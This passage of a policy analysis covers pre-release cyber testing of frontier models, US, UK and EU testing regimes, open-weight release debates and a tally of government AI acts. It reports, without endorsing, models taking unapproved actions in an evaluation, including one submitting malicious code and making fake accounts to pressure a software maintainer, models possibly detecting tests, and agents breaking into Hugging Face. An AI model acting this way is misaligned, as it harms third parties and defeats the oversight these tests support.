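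AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Security experts reviewed the design, and nobody planted a weakness. The purpose, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, was to see whether models could find and use a route into such a network by themselves. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

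| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which is enough to establish that its success was not due to chance. If its true success rate were 78 percent, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5 percent of the time.

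The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the institute had disabled the safeguards against hacking, so the results don't describe the public version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other limits. The network was smaller than most company networks and had automated defences but no security team watching it. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, though no login details. AISI still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing the range doesn't show the upper limit of the models' abilities.

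AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, on 17 November. AISI published its own results on 1 December, about two weeks after the model came out.

The results mattered because of an if-then commitment in OpenAI's framework. A model can reach the framework's "Critical" level by carrying out new attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI concluded that its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra anyway, with tighter safeguards on hacking help and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access.

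It isn't clear how much difference the institute made. OpenAI had said before the first Astra model came out that it could not rule out the Critical level, and had already stepped up work on safeguards. But AISI's test gave people outside OpenAI a reason to believe the rating. It also gave defenders a warning, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

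### From safety institutes to security institutes

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. AISI describes the change as a shift to a clearer and more focused remit.

The American institute grew out of promises that the Biden administration negotiated with companies in 2023. The companies agreed to let the government test new models before release, and the government needed somebody to design the tests. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute around the time of that autumn's AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. Congress never authorised or funded the institute, so the Commerce Department paid for a small staff out of what Reich calls "couch change". Stanford University lent Reich to the institute at no cost to the government.

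The US AI Safety Institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. MeriTalk reported that the administration later renegotiated both agreements to reflect its priorities. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

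The institute's purpose changed along with its name, though perhaps less than it sounds. Reich points out that the institute had always concentrated on national security, which is why he expected the new administration to find it useful. But NIST now also wants the agreements to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". This goal serves the national-lead program and has little to do with whether a particular model is safe.

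### Voluntary in law, less so in practice

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, set up the current American system. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other bodies maintain a classified test of hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides which models do well enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. A draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. Under the order, none of this authorises a compulsory licence or clearance.

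Companies may still find it hard to refuse. Lawyers writing for Mondaq thought that participation could become nearly mandatory, because a company that stayed out would risk its reputation and attract scrutiny. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) go further and say the administration's current approach amounts to licensing. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that in June the Commerce Department required export licences for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways past their safeguards. If that is right, the government has at least one legal way to obstruct a release, although Congress did not design it for that purpose.

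In Britain, companies also submit models by agreement to AISI, a research organisation inside a government department, not a regulator. The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by simulating attacks. Developers run these evaluations themselves and don't need official approval before release, but the EU's AI Office can demand access to run its own, and the European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn.

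| | Must a developer test? | Must it give the government access? | Can the government block or withdraw a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No general federal duty | No, but refusing may be costly | No general power |
| United Kingdom | No general duty | No | No general power |
| European Union | Yes, above a threshold | If the AI Office demands it | Yes |

### A gate, a trigger or a screen

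Supporters of a halt would make release conditional on testing. The developer would have to show that a model is safe, and a model that failed, or that nobody knew how to test, could not be released. This would give them only part of what they want, because testing before release doesn't stop a company from training the model. The MIRI draft treaty therefore requires approval before training.

Supporters of conditional scaling see a test as the trigger in an if-then commitment. The Astra case worked this way, except that OpenAI both set the threshold and judged the safeguards.

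People who put the national lead first can treat testing as a way for the government to learn which American models to protect from theft and which foreign ones to worry about. When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, American testers can examine the model without the company's permission, but only after its release. In July 2026 the American and British institutes published a joint study of a Chinese model, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It included a test of how often models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

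The programs also suggest different partners for the institutes. Reich describes two possible international networks, one based on democracy and human rights, which would exclude China, and one based on the science of safety, which would admit any government willing to join. Supporters of a global halt need something like the second network, since a treaty would require tests that China also trusts.

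Amodei's June 2026 proposal would require outside tests of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, but only on those four grounds and with protection against political favouritism. Amodei compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft.

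In 2023 and 2024 he did not want compulsory testing. He thought a law would probably impose useless requirements and miss the real dangers, so Anthropic backed laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. He changed his mind after Mythos Preview showed how well a model could hack. OpenAI also called for compulsory testing by CAISI that June, according to The Decoder.

Private testers are the weakest part of the plan. If developers can choose among several, they have a reason to choose the most lenient, and the government would have to inspect the testers almost as closely as the models. A government agency would avoid this problem but may struggle to pay enough to hire the people it needs.

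By December 2026 members of Congress had published three bills, any one of which would let the American government block dangerous models rather than only screen them. Stan (2026) had reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators wanted the government to have that power.

### What a test can miss

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. In one exercise, AISI ran seven models 122 times and found them taking actions that nobody had approved. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though AISI says no harm resulted. If a later model behaved well in the same exercise, AISI would still have to work out whether the model was safer or had detected the test.

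This problem affects some results much more than others. A model can hide an ability, but it can't fake breaking into a network, so the Zero Energy result stands whether or not the models recognized the test. A reassuring result is weaker evidence, especially about how a model will behave.

The incident also showed that testing can be dangerous. AISI tightened its security afterwards, and it ran Zero Energy without internet access. Working offline is safer, but it may give a model another clue that it is being tested.

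Short access makes testers more likely to miss a capability. A model that succeeds in 30 percent of attempts, as Mythos Preview did on the earlier range, will fail three times in a row about a third of the time, so a tester with time for only three runs could easily conclude that it can't do the task. The runs are also getting longer. At GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours, a four-day window fits only two consecutive runs, although testers can run several at once.

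The model may also improve after the test. After its pre-release testing of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version that did better at hacking. Both institutes keep testing after release, which can catch such improvements, but by then any harm may already have begun.

Tests also go out of date quickly. AISI expected the Zero Energy range to last much longer than it did. METR estimates that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about 2.6-fold in the five months it takes to build such a range.

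The most serious gap is that a check before release comes too late to cover what companies do with a model before then. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests, and a company can automate its research with a model it never sells. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act, one of the December bills, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release, much like the embedded evaluators in Amodei's pacing plan. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

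### Goodwill and cover

Voluntary testing depends on companies continuing to cooperate. Reich thinks they will, because a company that lets the government test its models can say it isn't the only one evaluating them, and may be better protected against liability if something goes wrong. He said in March 2025 that, as far as he knew, no company had left the arrangement after the change of administration.

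That is a good reason to expect that companies will accept tests, though not that they will accept a veto. It also supports the charge that testing gives companies cover. Reich often worried that people would mistake the institute for a safety certification agency, when it tested for only a narrow range of dangers. A company could release a risky model and give customers the wrong impression by mentioning that the government had examined it.

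AISI's handling of Zero Energy partly answers this charge. The institute published a result that was unflattering to the model, along with the setup error and the other limits. The charge would be harder to answer in the American system, where the main test of hacking ability is classified and outsiders can't see how a model did.

In September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls, which Duball describes as self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. These auditors may get longer access than a government institute does, but they have a reason to go easy on a company that chooses and pays them.

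### Agreement on access, not on the veto

The programs' shared aim is that someone independent of the developer should know what a frontier model can do before the public gets it. This is modest, but a person who thinks any official preview slows innovation too much could still reject it. The surveys suggest that experts overwhelmingly accept it.

Supporters of all three programs can back a requirement to give testers access. The power to block a release is a separate policy instrument because it needs a different legal authority. Amodei and supporters of a halt want that power. People who want a national lead mainly for commercial or military reasons have less use for it, and the June order expressly avoids creating it.

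The proposals differ most on when to test, which models to test and what counts as a pass. The tests could come before a company uses a model internally, before it shares the model with partners or before it sells it. The NSA selects models by their hacking ability, while Amodei would select them by compute. The pass mark matters most, and nobody has proposed one that all three programs would accept. As with if-then commitments, a strict enough pass mark would amount to a halt, while a law that required only a completed report might delay a release by four days.

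## Restrictions on releasing model weights

Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can do little about problems it discovers after publishing the weights. Most experts in the 2023 survey wanted companies to withhold the weights of powerful models unless they could show that release was safe, but about one in seven disagreed. In July 2026 much of the American AI industry was at odds with Anthropic over the issue, which also divides people who otherwise support the same program.

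### What changes when weights are public

Users of a closed model send their requests to computers the developer controls, so the developer can screen those requests, ban abusive customers, repair faults and withdraw the model. Once it releases the weights, it can do none of this for copies that other people run. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) points out that a company can always release a closed model's weights later, but can never undo the release.

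Anyone who has a model's weights can train away its refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Most users lack the skill to do either, but one skilled person can publish an altered copy for everyone else.

The largest models are still awkward to run. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs a terabyte of memory, or at least thirteen H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. It won't run on a laptop, but a small company or a criminal group could run it. A thirteen-chip cluster is also below the sixteen-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so inspectors would not know about it.

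Releasing weights also has large benefits. Researchers can examine a model's inner workings and check its developer's claims about it. Hospitals can run a model on their own machines and keep patients' data there, and people can adapt a model to a language that its developer ignored. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

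### Who has to prove what

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made the best-known case for restricting the release of weights in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They argued that publishing the weights of some highly capable models expected soon might do more harm than good, and that in those cases developers should withhold the weights, at least at first. Developers could still provide many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving researchers and auditors special access.

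Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues replied, in effect, that advocates of limits had not shown how much harm open models add. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), they proposed measuring marginal risk, the risk open models add to that from existing tools such as search engines and closed models. An analyst would identify a threat, estimate the existing risk and the strength of existing defences, look for evidence that open models add to the risk, assess how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and state any assumptions. They found that most studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps.

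Measuring the risk that an open model adds is sensible, but the answer depends on the baseline. Suppose a malicious group has a 2 percent chance of success with a search engine, 2.5 percent with a closed model that usually refuses to help, and 6 percent with the same model after someone removes its safeguards. An open model of equal ability adds no risk if the analyst compares only what the two models can do. It adds 3.5 percentage points if the analyst compares how much help the group can get from each.

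Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even when each looks acceptable. If every new model raises the existing risk by 10 percent and then becomes part of the baseline for the next, ten releases multiply the risk by 2.6. A regulator could prevent this by measuring every model against the tools available on a fixed date.

Supporters of limits have a good argument, which is that a company can't take back a dangerous model's weights once it publishes them, but can still publish a harmless model's weights after a six-month delay. This justifies putting the burden of proof on the developer when a model is close to the frontier. The argument is much less persuasive for a model that does nothing new, and a delay also hurts the people who would have used the model in the meantime.

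### Lower thresholds and staged release

Several proposals would restrict the release of only some models, or restrict release only in the first months after development. A detailed proposal comes from Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models.

They would treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, since its developer can't rely on monitoring. They leave how much lower to "a holistic judgment". Testers would measure what a well-resourced attacker could get from the model after retraining it, because its behaviour at release is a poor guide to that. Developers could publish the weights of models with broadly acceptable risks, restrict or stage the release of riskier ones, and suspend the release of models that cross a red line.

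Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people gained access through the company's servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The early stages give defenders time to find and fix software flaws before attackers have the model. But the company still can't take back the weights once it publishes them, so the process depends on its willingness to stop before that stage.

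The framework does not cover loss of control, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Supporters of a halt have reason to object, because if a model began acting against people's interests, its developer could shut down its own servers but not thousands of copies running elsewhere.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data, which leaves less for an attacker to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological threats.

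A simple program searched every document for terms on a blocklist. The strictest filter discarded any document with two or more of these terms, which removed 8 to 9 percent of the total. A milder version used a small AI classifier on part of the data to avoid discarding documents that were probably harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability on unrelated tests. When they then tried to teach the models the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after the initial training resisted less than a tenth as much.

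That is a big improvement on earlier safeguards, which could often be undone within a few hundred training steps. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 percent of the models' original training text, so the result doesn't show what an attacker with plenty of money and time could do. The tests also measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon, and the models were tiny by 2026 standards.

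Filtered models could still use dangerous information when a user supplied it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats this as an unsolved problem because the usual remedies, refusal and monitoring, no longer work once the weights are released. O'Brien and colleagues note that the risk is somewhat reduced because someone who can already find the right document gains less from having a model read it.

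Later work has made the result look less secure. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) found that the advantage of filtering could disappear or reverse, though only in short runs of 293 steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for more research on filtering and notes that nobody yet understands which capabilities it works for. Filtering will probably work less well for hacking than for biology. A developer can leave out most texts on dangerous viruses and still have a useful general model, but a model that is good at writing and repairing software has already learned much of what an attacker needs.

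### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026, after reports that American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others published a letter against restrictions. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 companies and organisations that had signed by 3 August. OpenAI and Google joined a few days late, as Masnick (2026) recounts on the technology blog Techdirt, and Anthropic did not sign.

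The letter argues that open weights make AI cheaper, strengthen competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. It concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released and that altered versions are hard to trace. But it says defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

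Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals or terrorists. He most fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, a risk that does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights.

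He repeated his calls for chip controls and compulsory testing, and asked for action against industrial-scale distillation. He added that the tests should cover all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputed the claim that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He thinks that in biology an attacker might need little time, while a defence would take years to deploy. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

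Masnick's headline about open models, that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good", is exaggerated but partly right. Chip controls and limits on distillation would make Chinese open models worse, and are partly intended to. Applying the same tests to open and closed models could also affect them very differently. If testers remove an open model's safeguards, as they should, it may fail where an equally capable closed model passes because of its developer's monitoring. If the government could also block dangerous models, as Amodei proposes, compulsory testing could stop the release of the most capable open models without any law against open weights.

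Companies have commercial interests on both sides of the debate over releasing weights. Nvidia sells the chips and Microsoft rents out the computers that people use to run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses customers to free ones. These interests are little evidence of which side is right about the risks from biology or hacking.

### How far behind open models are

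The argument over added risk depends heavily on how far open models trail closed ones. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues cited estimates of six to twelve months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on 3 December 2026 by finding when a public closed model first matched the best open model's score. Epoch AI tracks the gap on its general index, while AISI and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, look at hacking ability.

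| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (American) | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General | Average of the best | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 6–7 months |

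These estimates cover only public models, and the gap grows each day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later.

The gap in ability between open and closed models can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. If the task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, as Mozilla assumes, they can complete tasks 1.7 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). With METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag gives a ratio of 2.3.

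The gap also gives defenders a rough idea of how long they have to prepare. If open models stay six to seven months behind, then by about June 2027 someone could publish the weights of a model that hacks as well as November's GPT-6.2 Astra, and users could remove any restrictions on it. That would test the case for limits much more severely than any release so far.

### Divisions inside each program

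OpenAI and Anthropic both have frameworks that tie safeguards to capabilities, but of the two, only OpenAI signed the letter. Karnofsky's argument against publishing weights applies only to models above his weapons threshold, so a supporter of conditional scaling can sign the letter if the models in question are below that threshold.

Supporters of a national lead disagree about whether American open models help or hurt. One view, also expressed in the letter, is that the United States leads by getting its technology used everywhere, and that if American companies don't release weights, the world's businesses and universities will build on Chinese models. Others argue that it makes little sense for a government to spend heavily on protecting weights from Chinese spies and then let companies publish them.

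The first view is currently stronger. The best American open model trails the best Chinese one by about three months on Raschka's measure, so publishing it gives China little that it doesn't already have. The second view would become much stronger if an American company published a frontier model.

People who want a halt have their own reason to care about weights, because governments enforcing a treaty could close a data centre but couldn't retrieve a model from everyone who had downloaded it. The more capable the last published models were, the more closely governments would have to watch ordinary computers. But models below the treaty's ceiling would raise few such worries, so a supporter of a halt need not oppose open weights in general.

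Safety researchers are divided too. EleutherAI, the research group where O'Brien works, signed the letter, as did Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities", because hospitals can't change tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, answered such worries by arguing that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more.

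The *Deep Ignorance* models are a good example of what researchers would lose under a broad restriction. O'Brien and colleagues published the weights, which allowed Rosati and colleagues to challenge the findings. But those models are small, so a limit on only the most capable models would not have affected them. The conflict between restricting weights and supporting research is over frontier models, where the alternative to public weights is access that a company can refuse or withdraw.

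### What governments have decided

American policy has consistently favoured open weights. In July 2024, while California was debating SB 1047, a safety bill that many open-model developers opposed, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the federal government not to restrict weights for the time being, but to collect evidence on marginal risk and be ready to act if the evidence changed. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration supported open weights more strongly. It called for leading American open models "founded on American values" and said the decision to publish belonged to the developer.

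The White House's 2026 framework for testing frontier models excludes open models, according to Axios, whose sources had been briefed on it. The Daily Signal reported that officials told companies in August they might include open models later. For now, the American government has no procedure for examining open models, which developers cannot withdraw after release as they can closed ones.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption by arguing that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties, so the same checkpoint would not protect the public equally for both. These differences are real, but they make a check before release more important for open models, because no later check can change the outcome.

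Washington has treated Chinese models as a separate matter. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes limits on their use as a fight over access and procurement. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put the models' developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist.

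The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork, but not from its requirements for the most powerful general-purpose models. In China, according to Tse and colleagues, a national standards body recommends that developers and open-source communities work together to disclose risks and define prohibited uses.

### What evidence would narrow the split

Most safety experts want to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them, but few people reject that aim, so this agreement is weak evidence of a shared policy program. A more contestable aim is to stop developers from publishing powerful weights until they have shown that release is safe. Most of the 2023 respondents accepted this, while the letter's signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", so the two groups disagree about who has to produce the evidence.

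AI safety experts are closer to agreement on testing models than on restricting their release. Amodei wrote that recent industry proposals would test the most capable models whether they were open or closed. The field is split over a separate power to stop publication of the weights. Even people who favour limits have not agreed on a capability threshold, a baseline for marginal risk or how long to delay release.

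Researchers could investigate some of this by extending the laboratory tests that Karnofsky describes to compare novices given a search engine, a closed model with safeguards, or an open model without them. If the open model made little difference, the case for limits would be weaker, at least for models of that strength. The letter's signatories would find it hard to dismiss a large difference.

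Security agencies could also record what happens after each major open release, including how soon attackers start using the model and how quickly defenders repair the flaws it finds. For data filtering, the most useful result would be a much larger model that still lacked dangerous biological knowledge after a well-funded team had spent months trying to train it in. Developers could then publish some models they would otherwise have to withhold, though probably not those good at hacking.

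## Which program governments adopted from 2023 onward

Governments seldom name the expert program they are following, and most of their texts on frontier AI mention both safety and competitiveness, so sorting them requires a fixed rule. An act counts as a halt if it forbids training or developing models beyond some limit until someone shows that it is safe to continue. It counts as conditional scaling if it allows development to continue but imposes duties based on a model's capability or scale. It counts as national lead if the government seeks an advantage over a rival country, either by denying the rival something or by removing rules at home. Any other act counts as "other", and the count excludes vetoed bills.

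A text's category depends on what the text requires or changes, not on its preamble. Deregulation has to be an exception, because only the stated purpose shows whether a government wants to beat a rival or simply dislikes rules.

### Promises and laws in 2023 and 2024

The Biden administration began with voluntary commitments from AI companies. When the White House announced them in July 2023, it also said it was preparing an executive order and would seek bipartisan legislation, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policies.

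Executive Order 14110 followed on 30 October. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to require developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results. No known model had reached that level. The order matched conditional scaling except that it gave officials no power to stop a run.

Two days later, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, issued the Bletchley Declaration at the British AI summit. The declaration gives developers of the most capable systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including testing them, but it creates no enforceable duty.

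The commitments that sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were much more exact. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below them. No other government-sponsored text comes as close to a commitment to halt development. But the companies set their own thresholds, and no government could enforce the promise. Less than two years later, Anthropic, one of the sixteen, revised its own policy to remove its general promise to stop.

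The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, turned conditional scaling into binding law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. A code of practice, published in July 2025, is one way for companies to show that they comply. Under its safety chapter, they define levels of risk in advance and say what they will do at each, which is an if-then commitment overseen by a regulator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

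### State laws in America

California nearly went as far as the EU. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them, and might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

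A year later he signed SB 53, also written by Senator Scott Wiener. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, disclose their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers. A company can mostly comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. New York's RAISE Act works in much the same way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

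Anthropic supported such laws partly because it was uncertain what to regulate. In his June 2026 essay on policy, Amodei also writes that safety advocates settled for measures that were "not enough" because nothing more seemed possible. Experts who wanted only transparency got their way, but those who wanted more, as supporters of SB 1047 clearly did, had less influence and got only what others would accept.

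### The federal turn of 2025

President Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, he signed an order making it American policy to strengthen the country's "global AI dominance". The AI Action Plan of July 2025, subtitled *Winning the Race*, set out how to do this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes this as a sharp departure from Biden's emphasis on risk, towards ensuring that the United States prevails, particularly over China. The plan asked officials to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks but put no duties on the companies that build them.

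The administration's allies then tried to remove the duties states were imposing. Senator Ted Cruz championed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill (StateScoop, *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement*). Republican leaders considered adding a similar measure to the annual defence bill that November. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025), a coalition of technology companies wanted this, with support from the White House's AI chief, but House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it.

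Trump responded with an executive order on 11 December. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung 2026) quotes his demand for "one Federal Standard" in place of fifty state regimes. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and asked White House staff to draft legislation to override them. The order's stated purpose was again American dominance in AI, which makes it a national-lead act by the rule above, though some of its supporters probably just wanted less regulation.

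### Where China's rules fit

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. A company whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the service to the public. The service's output must also uphold "core socialist values".

These rules count as "other", although they resemble conditional scaling in requiring a product to meet conditions before release. The duty depends on a service's influence over the public, not on whether the model could escape control or help someone build a weapon, and regulators mostly check the model's output. The governance framework of 2025 names loss of control as a danger, but it is guidance and not binding. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 would count as national lead, but it predates 2023.

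Chinese regulators can already keep a model off the market, a power American regulators mostly lack. To adopt conditional scaling, Chinese regulators would need to measure something different, but they wouldn't need a new kind of authority.

### The count for 2023 to 2025

| Act | Date | Program | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls (one continuing policy) | From 2022 | National lead | Chip sellers only, for the most part |
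| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | Conditional scaling | No |
| China's Interim Measures | August 2023 | Other | Yes |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Conditional scaling | Yes, until January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Conditional scaling, loosely | No |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Conditional scaling | No |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Conditional scaling | Yes |
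| Revocation of Order 14110 and the order that replaced it | January 2025 | National lead | No |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Conditional scaling | No, but it helps to show compliance |
| US AI Action Plan | July 2025 | National lead | No |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Conditional scaling | Yes |
| Order against state AI laws | December 2025 | National lead | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Conditional scaling | Yes |

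Eight of the thirteen acts put conditional scaling into effect, four pursue a national lead, one does neither, and none is a halt. These totals deserve little weight because they count a paragraph in a declaration the same as a European law. Half of the eight conditional acts bind nobody. The other four bound developers, but three of them mainly required disclosure. Only the EU's law obliges developers to reduce the risks they find.

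All four national-lead acts came from the US federal government. In 2023 and 2024, however, the Biden administration required reports from American developers as well as keeping advanced chips from Chinese ones, so the usual story that Washington chose the race with China is too simple for those years. This combination is close to what Amodei recommends. In 2025 the federal government dropped the reporting requirement but kept most of the chip restrictions.

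### Washington returns to testing

The first part returned in 2026 in voluntary form. Claude Mythos Preview had shown in April how well a model could hack, and the White House drafted an order on reviewing such models. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but cancelled. Fortune (2026) reported that he told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), several prominent technology executives had reportedly objected to the draft.

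The version Trump signed on 2 June had the shorter review period of 30 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling this the industry's latest victory over federal oversight. But Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the text is nearly identical to a draft that leaked in May. If both are right, the executives won a shorter review period but left the rest of the order largely unchanged.

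Trump's new order only partly resembles the Biden requirement he had revoked, though PPC Land, a trade news site, thought the two were closely matched. Biden's order compelled companies to report their own test results. The new order goes further by inviting companies to let officials examine the model itself, but they can decline.

Officials met the August deadline for finishing the framework that puts the order into practice. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that they still hadn't published it on 10 September. Public knowledge of it comes mostly from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the review, a company would keep the model in a high-security environment,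 limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Several officials would take part in the review instead of a single agency. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw a draft, according to The Next Web, and the thresholds are classified.

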